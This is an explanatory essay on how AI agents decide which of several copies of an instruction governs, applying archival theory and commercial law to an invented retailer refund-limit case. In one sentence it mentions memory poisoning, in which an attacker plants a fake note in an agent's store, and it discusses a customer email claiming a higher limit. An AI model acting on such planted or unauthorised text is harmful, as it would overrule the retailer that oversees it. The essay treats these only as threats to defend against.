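# Which Copy of an Instruction Is Authoritative in AI Agent Systems

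## How one instruction becomes many records

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. People give agents written instructions, and the same instruction often ends up in several places. A company may set a rule in a policy document, repeat it in a file that its agent loads, and mention it again in a conversation, while the agent keeps its own notes and summaries. If the company later changes the rule and someone updates only some of these texts, the agent has different versions of one instruction and must choose which to follow.

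The authoritative copy is the version that governs when copies differ. Lawyers and archivists had to identify it among paper duplicates long before there were agents, and much of their vocabulary applies to agents too. In archival terms, a record is a document that someone makes or receives in the course of an activity and keeps as evidence of that activity or for use in it. A company's refund policy is a record, and an agent's note about the policy can reasonably count as one too.

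### What an agent works from

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". On each pass through the loop, software assembles a body of text, called the context, and sends it to the model, which produces the next step. Engineers measure the context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. Several of Anthropic's current Claude models have a window of one million tokens, according to the documentation for Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

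Between requests, the model keeps nothing of the conversation. Bryson (2026), in *A Diary It Rereads Every Time*, compares the context to a diary that somebody hands the model at the start of every request and that it must read before writing anything. What users call an agent's memory is mostly text that the surrounding software resends, summarises, searches or stores. A written instruction can therefore guide an agent only if some copy of it reaches the context. If software loads an obsolete copy of a company policy every morning but never loads the version on the company intranet, the obsolete copy will guide the agent, however good the intranet version's legal standing.

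Rules that software enforces are an exception. A retailer can build a limit into its payment system, which will then refuse any transaction over that limit, whatever the model has read. Anthropic explains in its guide to Claude Code's memory that the program enforces permission settings regardless of what the model decides, while written instructions shape the model's behaviour but don't guarantee compliance.

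Even with larger windows, agents need to store text elsewhere. *Effective context engineering* describes "context rot", a decline in a model's ability to recall information accurately as its window fills. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that a longer window does not store text between sessions or provide a way to delete items or control access to them. Designers therefore keep text outside the window and bring parts of it back. They often borrow terms from psychology. *AgentMemBench* (2026), for example, uses "working memory" for the live context window, "episodic memory" for a record of past experiences, and "semantic memory" for factual knowledge distilled from those experiences. One rule can pass through all three, and the distilled version may omit the occasion on which the agent learned it.

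### Where instructions persist

The system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of the conversation, usually to set the agent's role and general rules. The software sends it again with each request.

An instruction file is a text file that the agent loads as standing guidance. Claude Code looks for files named CLAUDE.md, and several coding agents use AGENTS.md. People write these files and share them with colleagues through version control. Claude Code adds the contents of CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt. Anthropic warns that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily".

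A memory store holds notes that the agent writes, or that software generates from its past work. Claude Code saves notes on things such as a user's corrections and preferences. At the start of every conversation, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index, whichever comes first. It opens the detailed files only when the model looks for them, so some remembered rules are present in every session and others are not. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can build memories in the background from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Memories* tells teams to keep required guidance in AGENTS.md or in version-controlled documentation, and to treat memories as an aid to recall.

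*Agentic Memory* (2026) sets out the basic operations on such a store: add, retrieve, update and delete. Its retrieval step finds notes by semantic similarity, or how close their meaning is to the matter at hand. This is a sensible way to find relevant notes, but it is poor at separating valid notes from outdated ones, because an old limit and its replacement are about equally similar to a question about limits.

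In compaction, software replaces a long conversation with a summary so that the agent can continue. Claude Code then re-reads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, but an instruction that the user gave only in conversation does not last unless the summary includes it.

A brief is the text one agent writes to hand part of its work to another. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a subagent (a separate agent that the main one starts for a subtask) normally begins without the parent's conversation. The parent passes it the brief as a single piece of text, which must include any decision the subagent needs. The subagent's final report also comes back as a single piece of text, and the parent may summarise it before a person sees it. The exception is a "fork", which starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far.

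### Verbatim copies, links and derived copies

A verbatim copy reproduces the words of the original. Claude Code's import command makes one when it appends the text of another tool's AGENTS.md to the matching CLAUDE.md. The documentation calls this a one-time copy, and later edits to one file don't carry over to the other. If somebody edits the original and forgets the duplicate, the duplicate goes out of date, but nothing in its text shows this. Records offices call such a duplicate a convenience copy. People keep it for ease of use, and it has no standing of its own while the official copy exists.

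A link avoids duplication by pointing to a single text, so an edit to that text reaches every file that links to it. A CLAUDE.md file can contain an import line that makes Claude Code load AGENTS.md alongside it, or it can be a symbolic link, a file-system entry that redirects to AGENTS.md. Links are more likely to break than to go out of date. On Windows, for example, Git (the most common version-control program) may turn a symbolic link into an ordinary text file, leaving a one-line CLAUDE.md in place of the instructions. An import line fails if the file's path contains a space without a backslash before it. A sentence asking Claude to read AGENTS.md is even less reliable, because the text enters the context only if the model opens the file.

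Even a working link produces a copy when the file is loaded into the context at launch. That copy can stay there after someone edits the file, so a long session may keep following the old instruction until something reloads the file.

A derived copy is a summary, paraphrase, memory note or brief made from an earlier copy. Like a verbatim copy, it can go stale, but it may also differ from its source from the start and may not mention that source. This makes it hard to correct, because a search for the exact wording of an old rule will find the verbatim copies but miss the paraphrases.

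The date on a memory file is a limited guide to whether an instruction is still current. Claude Code stamps many of its memory files with the time of writing, which Anthropic presents as a sign of how current the fact is. But if an agent rewrites an old note today, the note gets today's date, whether or not anyone has checked the rule behind it. Claude Code also deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps memory files until the user or Claude edits or deletes them, so a note can outlast the conversation that would have shown what the user actually said.

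Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that, before any of these difficulties arise, an agent has to decide what is worth remembering without knowing what comes next. A summary of that work on the PyTorch Korea forum, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), reports that unverified guesses and old records hindered later tasks in Anthropic's experiments. UT Austin's *Repository memory*, a set of teaching slides, gives the example of a project that needs a workaround and tells agents to use it in AGENTS.md. Somebody later fixes the code but leaves the note in place, so every later session starts with a requirement that is no longer needed.

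An outdated note can be worse than no note. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports a test in which an agent with append-only memory, which adds notes and never removes any, scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. This "full-reversal" test is close to the worst case for old notes, and it does not show that memory is harmful when facts are stable.

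### An invented example: the refund rule

The following example is invented. A retailer uses an agent to answer customers and issue refunds. Refunds above $200 used to need a manager's approval. The company has since lowered the limit to $100. Five texts within the agent's reach bear on the matter:

- The policy document has the new limit of $100.
- The project file, which is the instruction file that the agent loads in every session, still has $200. A member of staff copied the old rule into it word for word.
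- A note in the agent's memory reads "refunds up to $200 are fine".
- The summary of a long conversation leaves the rule out, although the user and the agent had discussed it.
- A customer has written in an email that the limit is $500.

Suppose a customer asks for $150 back. Under the policy document, a manager has to approve the payment. An agent relying on the project file, the memory note or the email would pay without asking, and an agent with only the summary would have no reason to ask. Four of the five texts therefore lead to the wrong result. Counting them would not help, particularly because the note probably comes from the same old rule as the project file, which would make the two a single piece of evidence for $200. If the agent delegates the payment to a subagent, the subagent's brief will repeat whichever figure the agent used, perhaps without its source.

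### Four questions about a copy

Asking whether a copy is reliable combines four questions, which can have different answers for the same text.

A copy is authentic if it is what it purports to be and has not been altered or corrupted. It is accurate if it correctly conveys the instruction it is meant to record. Its author had the right to issue it if that person or body had the authority to set such a rule for this agent. It is in force if the rule has taken effect and no later rule has replaced it. The answers for the refund rule are as follows.

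| Copy | Authentic? | Accurate? | Right to issue? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy document: $100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Project file: $200 | Yes | Yes, as a copy of the old rule | Yes, the company set the old rule | No |
| Memory note: "up to $200 are fine" | Yes, the agent wrote it | No | No, the agent can only report a rule | No |
| Conversation summary: no limit | Yes | Incomplete | It contains no rule to issue | It contains no rule to apply |
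| Customer's email: $500 | Yes, the customer sent it | No | No | No, and it never was |

The project file is a genuine and accurate copy of a rule the company was entitled to make, but its wording does not show that the rule has lapsed. The agent can learn that only from another source, such as the policy document or a notice of the change.

The memory note was already wrong when the agent wrote it. The old rule covered only when a manager had to approve a refund, not whether the customer was owed one. The word "fine" makes a limit on the agent's discretion read almost like permission to pay. Updating the figure in the note to $100 would not correct this error.

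The summary leaves out a rule. Each sentence in it may be true, so checking its contents alone would find no error. The omission would show up only if someone compared the summary with the conversation or the policy.

How the agent should treat the email depends on what may be called source authority, meaning what an item's origin entitles an agent to do based on it. The company's mail system can confirm that the customer sent the message, but this gives the customer no more power over refund limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" at the core of the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI gives each instruction an authority level so that a model can resolve conflicts between the company, developers and users. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that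 developers direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the work within the boundaries set by both. So even if the refund agent counts the customer as its user, the customer cannot lift a limit that the retailer has imposed.

OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the hierarchy was fundamentally unchanged. According to Newsroom America, a new part of the document explains how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. Under that approach, the memory note is evidence of what the retailer wants, but the retailer's current statement is better evidence.

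It can be hard to tell whether a rule is still in force even when there is only one copy. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling a research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. The field then moved towards preprints and papers from AI companies, and for months the forgotten line in a memory file filtered them out without producing an error. The line was authentic and accurate, and Illingworth had the authority to issue it. It was also technically still in force, because Illingworth had never withdrawn it. The rule had outlived its purpose, but only Illingworth could decide to end it. The retailer has already decided to end the $200 limit, but not every copy has been updated.

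Other combinations are possible. A fraudster might forge a message from a manager that states the correct limit of $100, so the message would be accurate but not genuine. A genuine memo from the finance director raising the limit from next month would pass every test today except the last. Memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants content in an agent's store, can produce a note that looks like the agent's own work but fails all four tests.

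The remedies therefore differ. Checking who sent a message would expose the fraudster but would not fix the project file, which needs a new figure or a link to the policy. The memory note needs rewriting from the source. The customer's email needs no correction because it was never an instruction, and the agent can keep it as a record of what the customer claimed.

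## What archival theory requires of a trustworthy record

Archivists have worked on the authenticity of copies longer than on the other three questions. Their methods come from diplomatics, the study of the form and origin of documents.

### From medieval charters to electronic records

In the seventeenth century, people still relied on medieval charters to support legal claims, and some were forgeries. In 1681, Jean Mabillon, a French Benedictine monk, published tests for detecting them. Heather MacNeil explains in *Contemporary Archival Diplomatics as a Method of Inquiry* that Mabillon described the correct form of a genuine document for a particular time and place, and included facsimiles of two hundred originals with reasons for accepting them. An examiner could then compare a doubtful charter with the known practice of the office that had supposedly issued it.

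Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, adapted the method to modern offices in six articles between 1989 and 1992. Duranti found that the elements of a medieval charter recur in modern records, although they look different. From 1994 to 1997, Duranti and Terry Eastwood used the method to define a trustworthy electronic record. MacNeil, their research assistant, later wrote that nobody had tested the project's hypotheses systematically.

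InterPARES, an international project that Duranti directed from 1999, tested the approach. Its researchers drew up a model of an ideal electronic record and compared it with working systems in four rounds of case studies. MacNeil reports in *Providing Grounds for Trust II* that a surprising number of the early systems did not appear to contain records, largely because their contents kept changing. The team also tried to list the features that each type of record needs to be authentic, but those features depended too heavily on local procedure. It was able to write general requirements.

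The problem of changing contents applies to agent memory too. Duranti, in *Archival Diplomatics of Digital Records*, defines a record's content as stable only if nobody can overwrite it, delete it or add to it. A memory note that an agent may rewrite at any time is not stable in this sense. As an alternative, Duranti suggests keeping the latest version together with a log of changes and the metadata (information about the record, such as its author and date). Pacheco, Guardado Da Silva and Vieira De Freitas (2023), in *A metadata model for authenticity in digital archival descriptions*, likewise hold that one verifies the integrity of a digital record through a preserved change log. A memory note therefore has a fair claim to be a record if its full edit history is kept, but a weak one if the agent overwrites it without trace.

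### Reliability, accuracy and authenticity

Duranti divides trustworthiness into authenticity, accuracy and reliability. The first two mean much the same as in the four questions about a copy. A record is reliable if it can be trusted as a statement of the facts it describes.

A record's reliability depends on how people make it. Duranti (2001), in *Concepts, Principles, and Methods for the Management of Electronic Records*, ties reliability to the completeness of the record's form and the organisation's control over its creation. The author must have the authority and capacity to issue the record. Authenticity depends on how people later transmit and store it, so careful storage cannot make an unreliable record reliable.

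These definitions suit reports of fact better than instructions, because a rule is neither true nor false. The retailer's policy document creates the $100 limit, so its trustworthiness depends on whether the right person issued it by the right procedure. The memory note only reports a limit, so its reliability depends on how well the agent understood the rule when it wrote the note.

Authenticity has two parts, identity and integrity. Identity is the set of attributes that distinguish a record from all others, such as its author, date and subject. Integrity means that the record is complete and uncorrupted in its essentials. InterPARES did not require every bit to survive. A plain-text copy of an email keeps its integrity if it still shows the author, recipients, date and content, whereas a map would need its colours. The refund policy could change font or file format without losing its integrity,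 but removing the words about a manager's approval would change its message.

### Drafts, originals and copies

Diplomatics also classifies a document by its status of transmission, the stage it has reached between drafting and copying. The examples again come from the invented retailer.

| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | A temporary version for correction | A proposal to lower the limit, before approval |
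| Original | The first complete record that can take effect | The approved policy as first issued |
| Authenticated original | An original with an official declaration that it is genuine | The policy with a company officer's signed statement |
| Copy in the form of an original | Identical to the original but made later | A duplicate of the policy file |
| Imitative copy | Same content and form, but distinguishable from the original | A scan with "copy" stamped on it |
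| Simple copy | Content only | The old rule's wording in the project file |
| Insert | An earlier document that a later one reproduces | A subagent's brief that quotes the policy in full |

Any of these copies becomes an authentic copy when the official keeper attests that it conforms to the record. The attestation is accepted until someone proves it wrong.

An agent that searches a shared folder may find a draft proposal with all the right headings and treat it as the rule. Paraphrases and summaries don't fit any row of the table, because they don't reproduce the original content. If an agent paraphrases or summarizes an instruction in a memory note, it is better to treat the note as a new record that the agent wrote. Showing that the note is authentic then proves only that the agent wrote it.

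Digital systems also blur the line between original and copy, since retrieving a file produces another copy. Duranti classifies the reproduction by who made it and why. If an organisation reproduces its own record to do its business, it remains the organisation's record, and staff should treat it as an original whenever they act on it. If an archive reproduces the record to preserve it, the reproduction is an authentic copy. This test favours the outdated project file, which the retailer made for its own business and uses every day.

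### Authenticity and authentication

Authenticity is a quality of the record, while authentication is a declaration that the record is authentic, made at a particular moment by someone with the authority to make it. A record can be authentic even if nobody has authenticated it, and an official can authenticate a forgery by mistake.

A digital signature, a common means of authentication, identifies the sender and shows whether anyone has altered the file since signing. Duranti compares it to a medieval seal, but notes that a seal expressed authority while a digital signature is only a mathematical expression. MacNeil adds that signatures are not enough to maintain authenticity over time and across changes of technology. A signature also doesn't show whether an instruction is still current. If the retailer had signed the project file when the limit was $200, the signature would still match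 the text today, even though the limit has since changed.

### The InterPARES requirements

InterPARES produced two sets of requirements. The benchmark requirements, A.1 to A.8, help an archivist decide whether to presume that an organisation's records are authentic. The presumption grows stronger as the organisation meets more of them and meets them more fully. An archive that issues copies must meet all of the baseline requirements, B.1 to B.3.

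Requirement A.1 lists the metadata that should stay attached to every record:

- **Persons:** the author, who has the authority to issue the record or in whose name someone issues it; the writer, who words it; the originator, whose electronic address produced or sent it; and the addressee.
- **Matter:** the action or subject the record concerns, and any attachments.
- **Dates:** when someone wrote, sent, received and filed it.
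- **Archival bond:** the link to earlier and later records of the same activity, often a classification code.
- **Handling:** the office that deals with the matter, and the office that keeps the official record.
- **Changes:** the types of annotation, and any technical modifications.

The distinction between author, writer and originator is useful for instruction files. In the retailer's project file, the author of the rule is the company, the writer is the employee who copied it, and the originator is the account that saved the change. Version control normally records the account, which does not show whether the company approved the text.

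The remaining requirements concern procedures and the evidence they leave.

| Requirement | What the organisation or archive must do | Metadata or other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Access | Control who may create, change, annotate, move or destroy records | User profiles and an audit trail (a log of actions on each record) |
| A.3 Loss and corruption | Prevent, discover and correct them | Backups and a log of later changes |
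| A.4 Technology | Protect records when media decay or systems change | Documentation of upgrades and migrations |
| A.5 Form | Set the form of record for each procedure | Templates and required fields |
| A.6 Authentication | Where necessary, decide which records need it, who does it and how | The rules and the resulting declarations |
| A.7 Multiple copies | Identify the authoritative record | The name of the office responsible for it |
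| A.8 Removal | Send the relevant documentation with records that leave the system | Identity, integrity and context metadata |
| B.1 Transfer and copying | Maintain custody and security, and keep content unchanged | Transfer registers and checks on copies |
| B.2 Reproduction | Document each reproduction and its effects | Date, person responsible, relation to the source, and known losses |
| B.3 Description | Describe the records' context and history | A summary of changes since creation |

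In the case studies, organisations relied mainly on access controls such as passwords, followed by rules against changing finished records, by audit trails and by backups. They took more care to protect integrity than to establish identity, and many systems did not capture the archival bond. This is a serious gap for an instruction, because the bond could lead a reader from an old rule to its replacement.

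### Custody as evidence

Custody is evidence because it narrows down who could have altered a record. The English archivist Hilary Jenkinson thought that, with unbroken custody, the chance of forgery was "practically nil". Kastenhofer disagrees in *The logic of archival authenticity*, arguing that custody has seldom been unbroken and that the organisations that create records sometimes forge them too.

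Kastenhofer describes how Thomas Lowry, an amateur historian, changed the year on a pardon by Abraham Lincoln from 1864 to 1865. The change made the pardon look like one of Lincoln's last acts, and the US National Archives put it on display. The forgery became known in 2011, after an archivist noticed that the 5 was darker than the other digits. Changing a digit in a text file leaves no such mark, so a reader depends on logs and earlier copies to detect the change.

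Poor controls can also discredit records that may have been kept honestly. Duranti gives the example of a Canadian inquiry into the deployment of troops to Somalia, which examined the message logs of the defence operations centre. The inquiry found blank entries and missing or duplicated serial numbers. Investigators could not determine whether anyone had tampered with the logs, because the centre had no standard procedures for them, no system audits and ineffective security. The commissioners concluded that the logs were not a reliable record.

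InterPARES expanded the idea of custody into a "chain of preservation", which covers storing, retrieving and presenting a record. For an agent, the chain would have to reach from the stored policy to the text in the context window. A secure policy folder would not help if the retrieval software cut off a paragraph about approvals.

According to Duranti, audit trails help to detect tampering only while records stay in the live system. If an agent copies a note into a brief, the note's edit history probably won't be copied with it. Duranti also wants a neutral party to take charge of migrating records once the organisation no longer needs them for its business. Agent memory often has no neutral keeper, since the same agent may write a note, edit it and act on it.

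### "Authoritative" in ISO 15489

The international standard ISO 15489, *Information and documentation — Records management* (2016), uses the term "authoritative record" for a record that has authenticity, reliability, integrity and useability. MoReq's *What is a record*, part of a European specification for records systems, explains useability as the ability to find, retrieve, present and interpret the record.

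An authoritative record in this sense is different from an authoritative copy. The retailer's old policy document can remain an authoritative record indefinitely because it is good evidence of what the limit used to be, even though it no longer governs refunds. Confusingly, InterPARES uses "authoritative record" in requirement A.7 for the record an organisation treats as official. That is much closer to an authoritative copy, although InterPARES accepts that there may be several for different purposes. Records offices designate official and convenience copies in their own ways.

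In March 2026, ISO registered a project to develop guidance for AI, *Information and documentation — Records management and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its scope includes AI-generated records.

### The refund rule under these requirements

The policy document has a strong presumption of authenticity if it names the issuing officer and the approval date, and only a few people can edit it. The retailer should also name the office that keeps the official version, which matters most when copies differ.

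The project file may do almost as well. Version control can show who saved the text, when, and every later change. But nothing in the file links the $200 rule to its replacement or identifies the policy as the official text. The file could satisfy most of the benchmark requirements and still lead the agent to pay $150 without asking.

The memory note is weak evidence of company policy. The agent is its writer, but the note doesn't name the rule's author or link to a source. Its single timestamp also doesn't distinguish between dates that InterPARES treats separately, such as when someone issued the rule and when the agent filed the note.

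The conversation summary fails requirement B.1 when offered as a copy, because its content differs from the conversation's. Requirement B.2 suggests partly remedying this by attaching a statement of what the summary was made from and what it is known to leave out. Even a link to the full conversation would let the agent check for a missing rule.

The customer's email may have the best identity metadata of the five. Its header gives the sender, recipient and time of sending, and the mail system can link it to earlier messages. This metadata is about who wrote the email and doesn't show who may set refund limits.

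Archival theory can therefore establish where each text came from and whether anyone has altered it. It does not determine whether $100 or $200 applies unless the retailer has linked the two rules or designated an official copy. None of the dates in requirement A.1 records when a rule lapses. Duranti's list of integrity metadata does include the existence and location of duplicates outside the system. With that information, the employee who changed the policy could have found the project file and changed it too.

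### MacNeil's argument about probability

Even a record's authenticity cannot be established with certainty. MacNeil argues in *Trusting Records in a Postmodern World* that tests of trustworthiness rest on inference. People who check a record usually did not witness its creation, so they rely on generalisations to infer what they cannot see from evidence they can, such as a signature or a log. One such generalisation is that strict control over record-keeping produces more truthful records.

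MacNeil traces this reasoning to the seventeenth century. John Locke held that most judgements about the world are judgements of probability, and that anyone weighing testimony should consider the number, integrity and skill of the witnesses and whether their accounts are consistent. Mabillon applied similar reasoning in his tests of charters. The InterPARES requirements, which MacNeil helped to write, are likewise meant to establish "circumstantial probability rather than certainty".

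MacNeil also draws on postmodern critics, who hold that records help construct the reality they seem to describe. On this view, a signature can silence questions about a record as well as guarantee it. MacNeil still sees a use for standards, because society needs records to hold people to account and a provisional judgement can be good enough to act on. But the generalisations behind the standards are products of their time, and archivists should be ready to revise them.

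For software that checks metadata, it follows that a pass is evidence for a particular conclusion and may be worthless for another. MacNeil gives no formula, but the standard rule of probability makes the point precisely:

*odds after the check = odds before × (chance of a pass if the claim is true ÷ chance of a pass if it is false)*

Suppose a check for alterations passes 99% of intact files and 1% of altered ones. A pass multiplies the odds that a file is intact by 99. But if the check passes current and superseded files equally often, a pass doesn't change the odds that the project file states the current limit, even if the file passes every day for a year.

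Metadata also need an honest and competent source. Pacheco and colleagues describe metadata as statements people make about a resource, choosing what to include and omit. If an agent labels its own note "from company policy", a program that reads the label has only the agent's claim about where the note came from. Such labels are weak evidence unless something independent supports them.

When the presumption of authenticity is weak, InterPARES calls for verification, a closer examination of the record and its context. The methods include comparing the record with copies kept elsewhere, checking registers and audit trails, and asking a trusted third party. The refund agent could similarly open the policy document before paying the $150 or, if it cannot find the document, ask the finance office. It should then log what it checked, for example "text unchanged since March; current validity not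 checked", because "verified" alone would not show whether the agent had confirmed that the policy still applies.

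## How law and records offices designate the governing copy

Under InterPARES requirement A.7, an organisation with several copies of a record must identify the authoritative one, but it can choose how. Lawyers and records managers use four methods:

- A rule names the copy, for example by stating in a company's procedures that the finance office's version of a policy governs.
- A registry, which is a list kept apart from the documents, points to the copy or to the person who holds it.
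- Control ties the copy to an identified person or office with the sole power to change or transfer it.
- Marks on every other copy show that it is only a copy.

Most working systems combine these methods, and the mix depends on the purpose. A records office needs to know which duplicate it must keep, while a lender needs to know who may collect a debt.

### Official and convenience copies

An organisation designates one copy of a record as the official copy to meet its record-keeping duties. *Official Record Copy*, a Texas State Library and Archives Commission guide for state and local government, defines it as the copy an office must keep for the full retention period that the rules set for that type of record. Any identical duplicates are convenience copies.

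Answering a reader's question, the Commission explained that the original is the first version an office created or received, while the official copy is the version the office decides to keep. The official copy can therefore be newer than the original, as when an office scans a paper letter and designates the scan.

The Commission's advice combines a rule with a very simple registry. It advises offices to write down who keeps the official copy, where and in what format. In its example, an executive assistant is the custodian of the records in a database and the executive officer is the backup. It also suggests saving the official copy in one place and putting shortcuts to it in other folders to reduce duplicates.

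Western Washington University's *Secondary (Duplicate) Copies* uses a broader category that includes data extracts, printouts, emails received as a "cc" and near-duplicate photographs. These are secondary only while the university keeps its primary copy.

In Texas, changing an official copy may create a new record. In the Commission's example, its training slides remain the same record if staff correct a phone number or log a few revised passages, but a full rewrite produces a new record that supersedes the old one. Going by how much of the text changed is sensible for slides, but it works poorly for rules because a small edit can change what a rule requires. Lowering a refund approval threshold from $200 to $100 alters a single digit, yet it changes who must approve every refund between those amounts. For an instruction, it is better to ask whether the change could alter what a reader does.

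The retailer's project file was a convenience copy only while it matched the policy. The memory note paraphrased the rule, so it was never a convenience copy.

### When two offices each hold an official copy

An organisation can have two official copies of the same record when the record serves a different function in each of two units, according to a passage on university records in the Society of American Archivists' glossary.

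Suppose the retailer's finance office uses the refund policy to decide who approves payments, while its internal auditors use it to check whether staff followed it. When the limit falls from $200 to $100, finance must replace its copy, but the auditors still need the old version to judge earlier payments. An agent searching for "official refund policy" could find either copy, since both are official. Each label should therefore include a function and a period, such as "governs refunds from 1 March" or "for auditing refunds before 1 March".

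### A single authoritative copy of a contract

Some documents carry a right to money or goods, so it matters who holds them. One example in US law is chattel paper, which combines a debt with either a lender's claim on specific goods or a lease of them. A dealer that sells a truck on instalments can sell the contract to a bank, which then collects the payments. If the dealer sold duplicates to two banks, both would claim the same money.

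A bank can take possession of a signed paper original, but an electronic file may have no comparable original. A comment to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that US states can adopt, notes that the "original" of a document might arguably exist only in a computer's working memory and disappear when someone saves it. Lawyers therefore use control as a substitute for possession.

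The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a model statute on commercial transactions, which states enact with variations. The Illinois General Assembly's *810 ILCS 5/9-105* shows section 9-105 before and after the 2022 amendments. Under the earlier text, a lender had control if the system for recording transfers reliably established that it was the party to which the chattel paper had been assigned. A system passed this test if it met six conditions:

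1. There is a single authoritative copy, which is unique, identifiable and, apart from the changes allowed below, unalterable.
2. The copy identifies the lender as the assignee, the party that received the contract.
3. The lender or its designated custodian receives and maintains the copy.
4. Nobody can make a copy or amendment that adds or changes an assignee without the lender's consent.
5. Readers can easily tell that every other copy, including a copy of a copy, is not authoritative.
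6. Readers can easily tell whether any amendment is authorised.

These conditions require both control by the lender and marks on copies and amendments. In an older version, the Ohio Revised Code's *Control of electronic chattel paper*, the six conditions were the entire test. The later Illinois text made them one way to pass a more general test, which let lenders use other designs.

Section 16 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act applies nearly the same conditions to "transferable records", the electronic equivalents of promissory notes and documents such as warehouse receipts. The issuer must expressly agree that the record is transferable. Anyone asked to pay can demand reasonable proof that the claimant has control of the record.

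The Act's drafters thought a third-party registry was probably the most effective way to meet the conditions. Their example was electronic cotton warehouse receipts, which already had a registry. Alston & Bird's *Structured Finance Spectrum* (2025) describes keeping the copy in an electronic vault as another way to establish control.

The analogy with agents is limited because a debtor needs to know whom to pay, whereas the refund agent needs to know the current rule. Keeping a single copy is also hard, because reading a file puts a copy of it in the agent's context. The old section 9-105 allowed copies if readers could recognise them as copies. Software could follow the same principle by labelling each text with its source and version as it loads.

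### What the 2022 amendments changed

The 2022 amendments keep the single-copy test and add an alternative that allows several authoritative copies. Under the alternative, the purchaser (a term that includes a lender that takes the contract as security) must be able to tell easily whether each electronic copy is authoritative, and to identify itself as the assignee by a name, number, cryptographic key or similar means. It must also have exclusive power to transfer control and to prevent others from adding or changing an assignee.

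A purchaser's power can count as "exclusive" even if the purchaser shares it with someone else or uses software that transfers control automatically. It is not exclusive if the purchaser cannot act without the other person, and that person either can act alone or transferred the contract to the purchaser.

Monitor Daily's *The Times, They Are A-Changin'* explains that the earlier UCC defined chattel paper as the record of a debt, whereas the amended version defines it as the right to payment that the record evidences. Several authoritative records, some paper and some electronic, may evidence a single right to payment. Under a new section, 9-314A, a lender can protect its claim by taking possession of the authoritative paper copies and control of the electronic ones. The drafters kept the old test "out of an abundance of caution", to reassure lenders that their existing systems would still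 work.

A note in the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment to LD 91* (2024) describes the new definition of control as more accurate and technologically flexible. However, the alternative has no equivalent of the old condition that readers can tell whether an amendment is authorised, which is a drawback for anyone borrowing the test for instructions. The retailer would need to keep that condition, because its problem began with a change of wording.

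Which test applies also depends on the state and the date. New York became the 33rd jurisdiction to adopt the amendments (Martinez, 2025, *New York adopts 2022 UCC amendments*), and they took effect there on 3 June 2026 (Cleary Gottlieb, 2026, *New York Emerging Technologies Amendments to the New York Uniform Commercial Code*). Ohio's governor signed the state's version in July, to take effect in early October (Zofchak and Guthrie, 2026, *Ohio Enacts HB 195, Modernizing the UCC for Digital Assets*).

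### Singularity and control in the UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2017) offers countries a Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records. The model law covers electronic equivalents of documents such as promissory notes and bills of lading, and leaves the existing law on those documents unchanged.

UNCITRAL dropped the requirement that a record be unique. In its explanatory note, it observes that it may be technically impossible to guarantee that an electronic record cannot be copied, and that paper never gave an absolute guarantee either. UNCITRAL instead uses singularity and control to prevent several people from claiming the same debt or goods. Singularity means that a reliable method identifies the record that entitles its holder to performance. Control means that a reliable method establishes one person's exclusive control of the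 record and identifies that person.

A record can be single without being under exclusive control, or the reverse. If a retailer has one policy file that every employee can edit, nobody has exclusive control of it. If only the finance office can edit the retailer's three policy files, it has exclusive control, but an agent still can't tell which file to follow.

UNCITRAL also avoided calling the record "authoritative", because the word might revive the idea of uniqueness and lead to litigation. The English text refers to "the electronic transferable record". The Chinese and Russian versions include a qualifier, since those languages have suitable words, and UNCITRAL intends all six language versions to have the same meaning.

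Control is a matter of fact and does not prove entitlement. A thief who has the finance director's password may control the policy file without any right to change the refund limit. The Model Law leaves entitlement to other law.

UNCITRAL's Model Law requires a method to be only "as reliable as appropriate" for its function. Factors in assessing reliability include access controls and independent audits, but a method also qualifies if it has in fact fulfilled its function. Amended information in a record must be identifiable as amended. When an electronic record replaces a paper one, the new record must state that the medium has changed, and the paper record ceases to have effect.

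### Statutes with many published copies

Statutes are instructions that many publishers reproduce. In the United States, the *Statutes at Large* print the acts of Congress in order of enactment. The US Code arranges the general and permanent laws by subject and incorporates later amendments. This makes the Code easier to use, since a reader of the *Statutes at Large* may have to piece together one rule from acts passed decades apart.

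Under section 112 of title 1 of the United States Code, the *Statutes at Large* are legal evidence of the laws they contain. Under section 204, the Code is ordinarily only "prima facie" evidence, which a court accepts unless someone shows that it is wrong. If the two conflict, the *Statutes at Large* prevail. But Congress has enacted some titles, about half of the Code, as law in their own right. Their text is itself legal evidence, so a reader does not need to go back to the earlier acts.

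The Supreme Court applied a predecessor of section 204 in *Stephan v. United States* (1943). Max Stephan, sentenced to death for treason, tried to appeal under a provision still printed in the Code. The Court refused because later legislation had ended that right of appeal, and printing the provision in the Code could not revive it. The retailer's project file likewise still contains an instruction that has been superseded.

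In 1952 the Code's editors also omitted a provision that let national banks in small towns sell insurance, because they mistakenly thought Congress had repealed it in 1918. The Supreme Court held in *U.S. National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America* (1993) that the provision was still law, treating misplaced quotation marks in a 1916 act as a clerical error. The Court therefore had to decide how to read the governing text even after identifying it.

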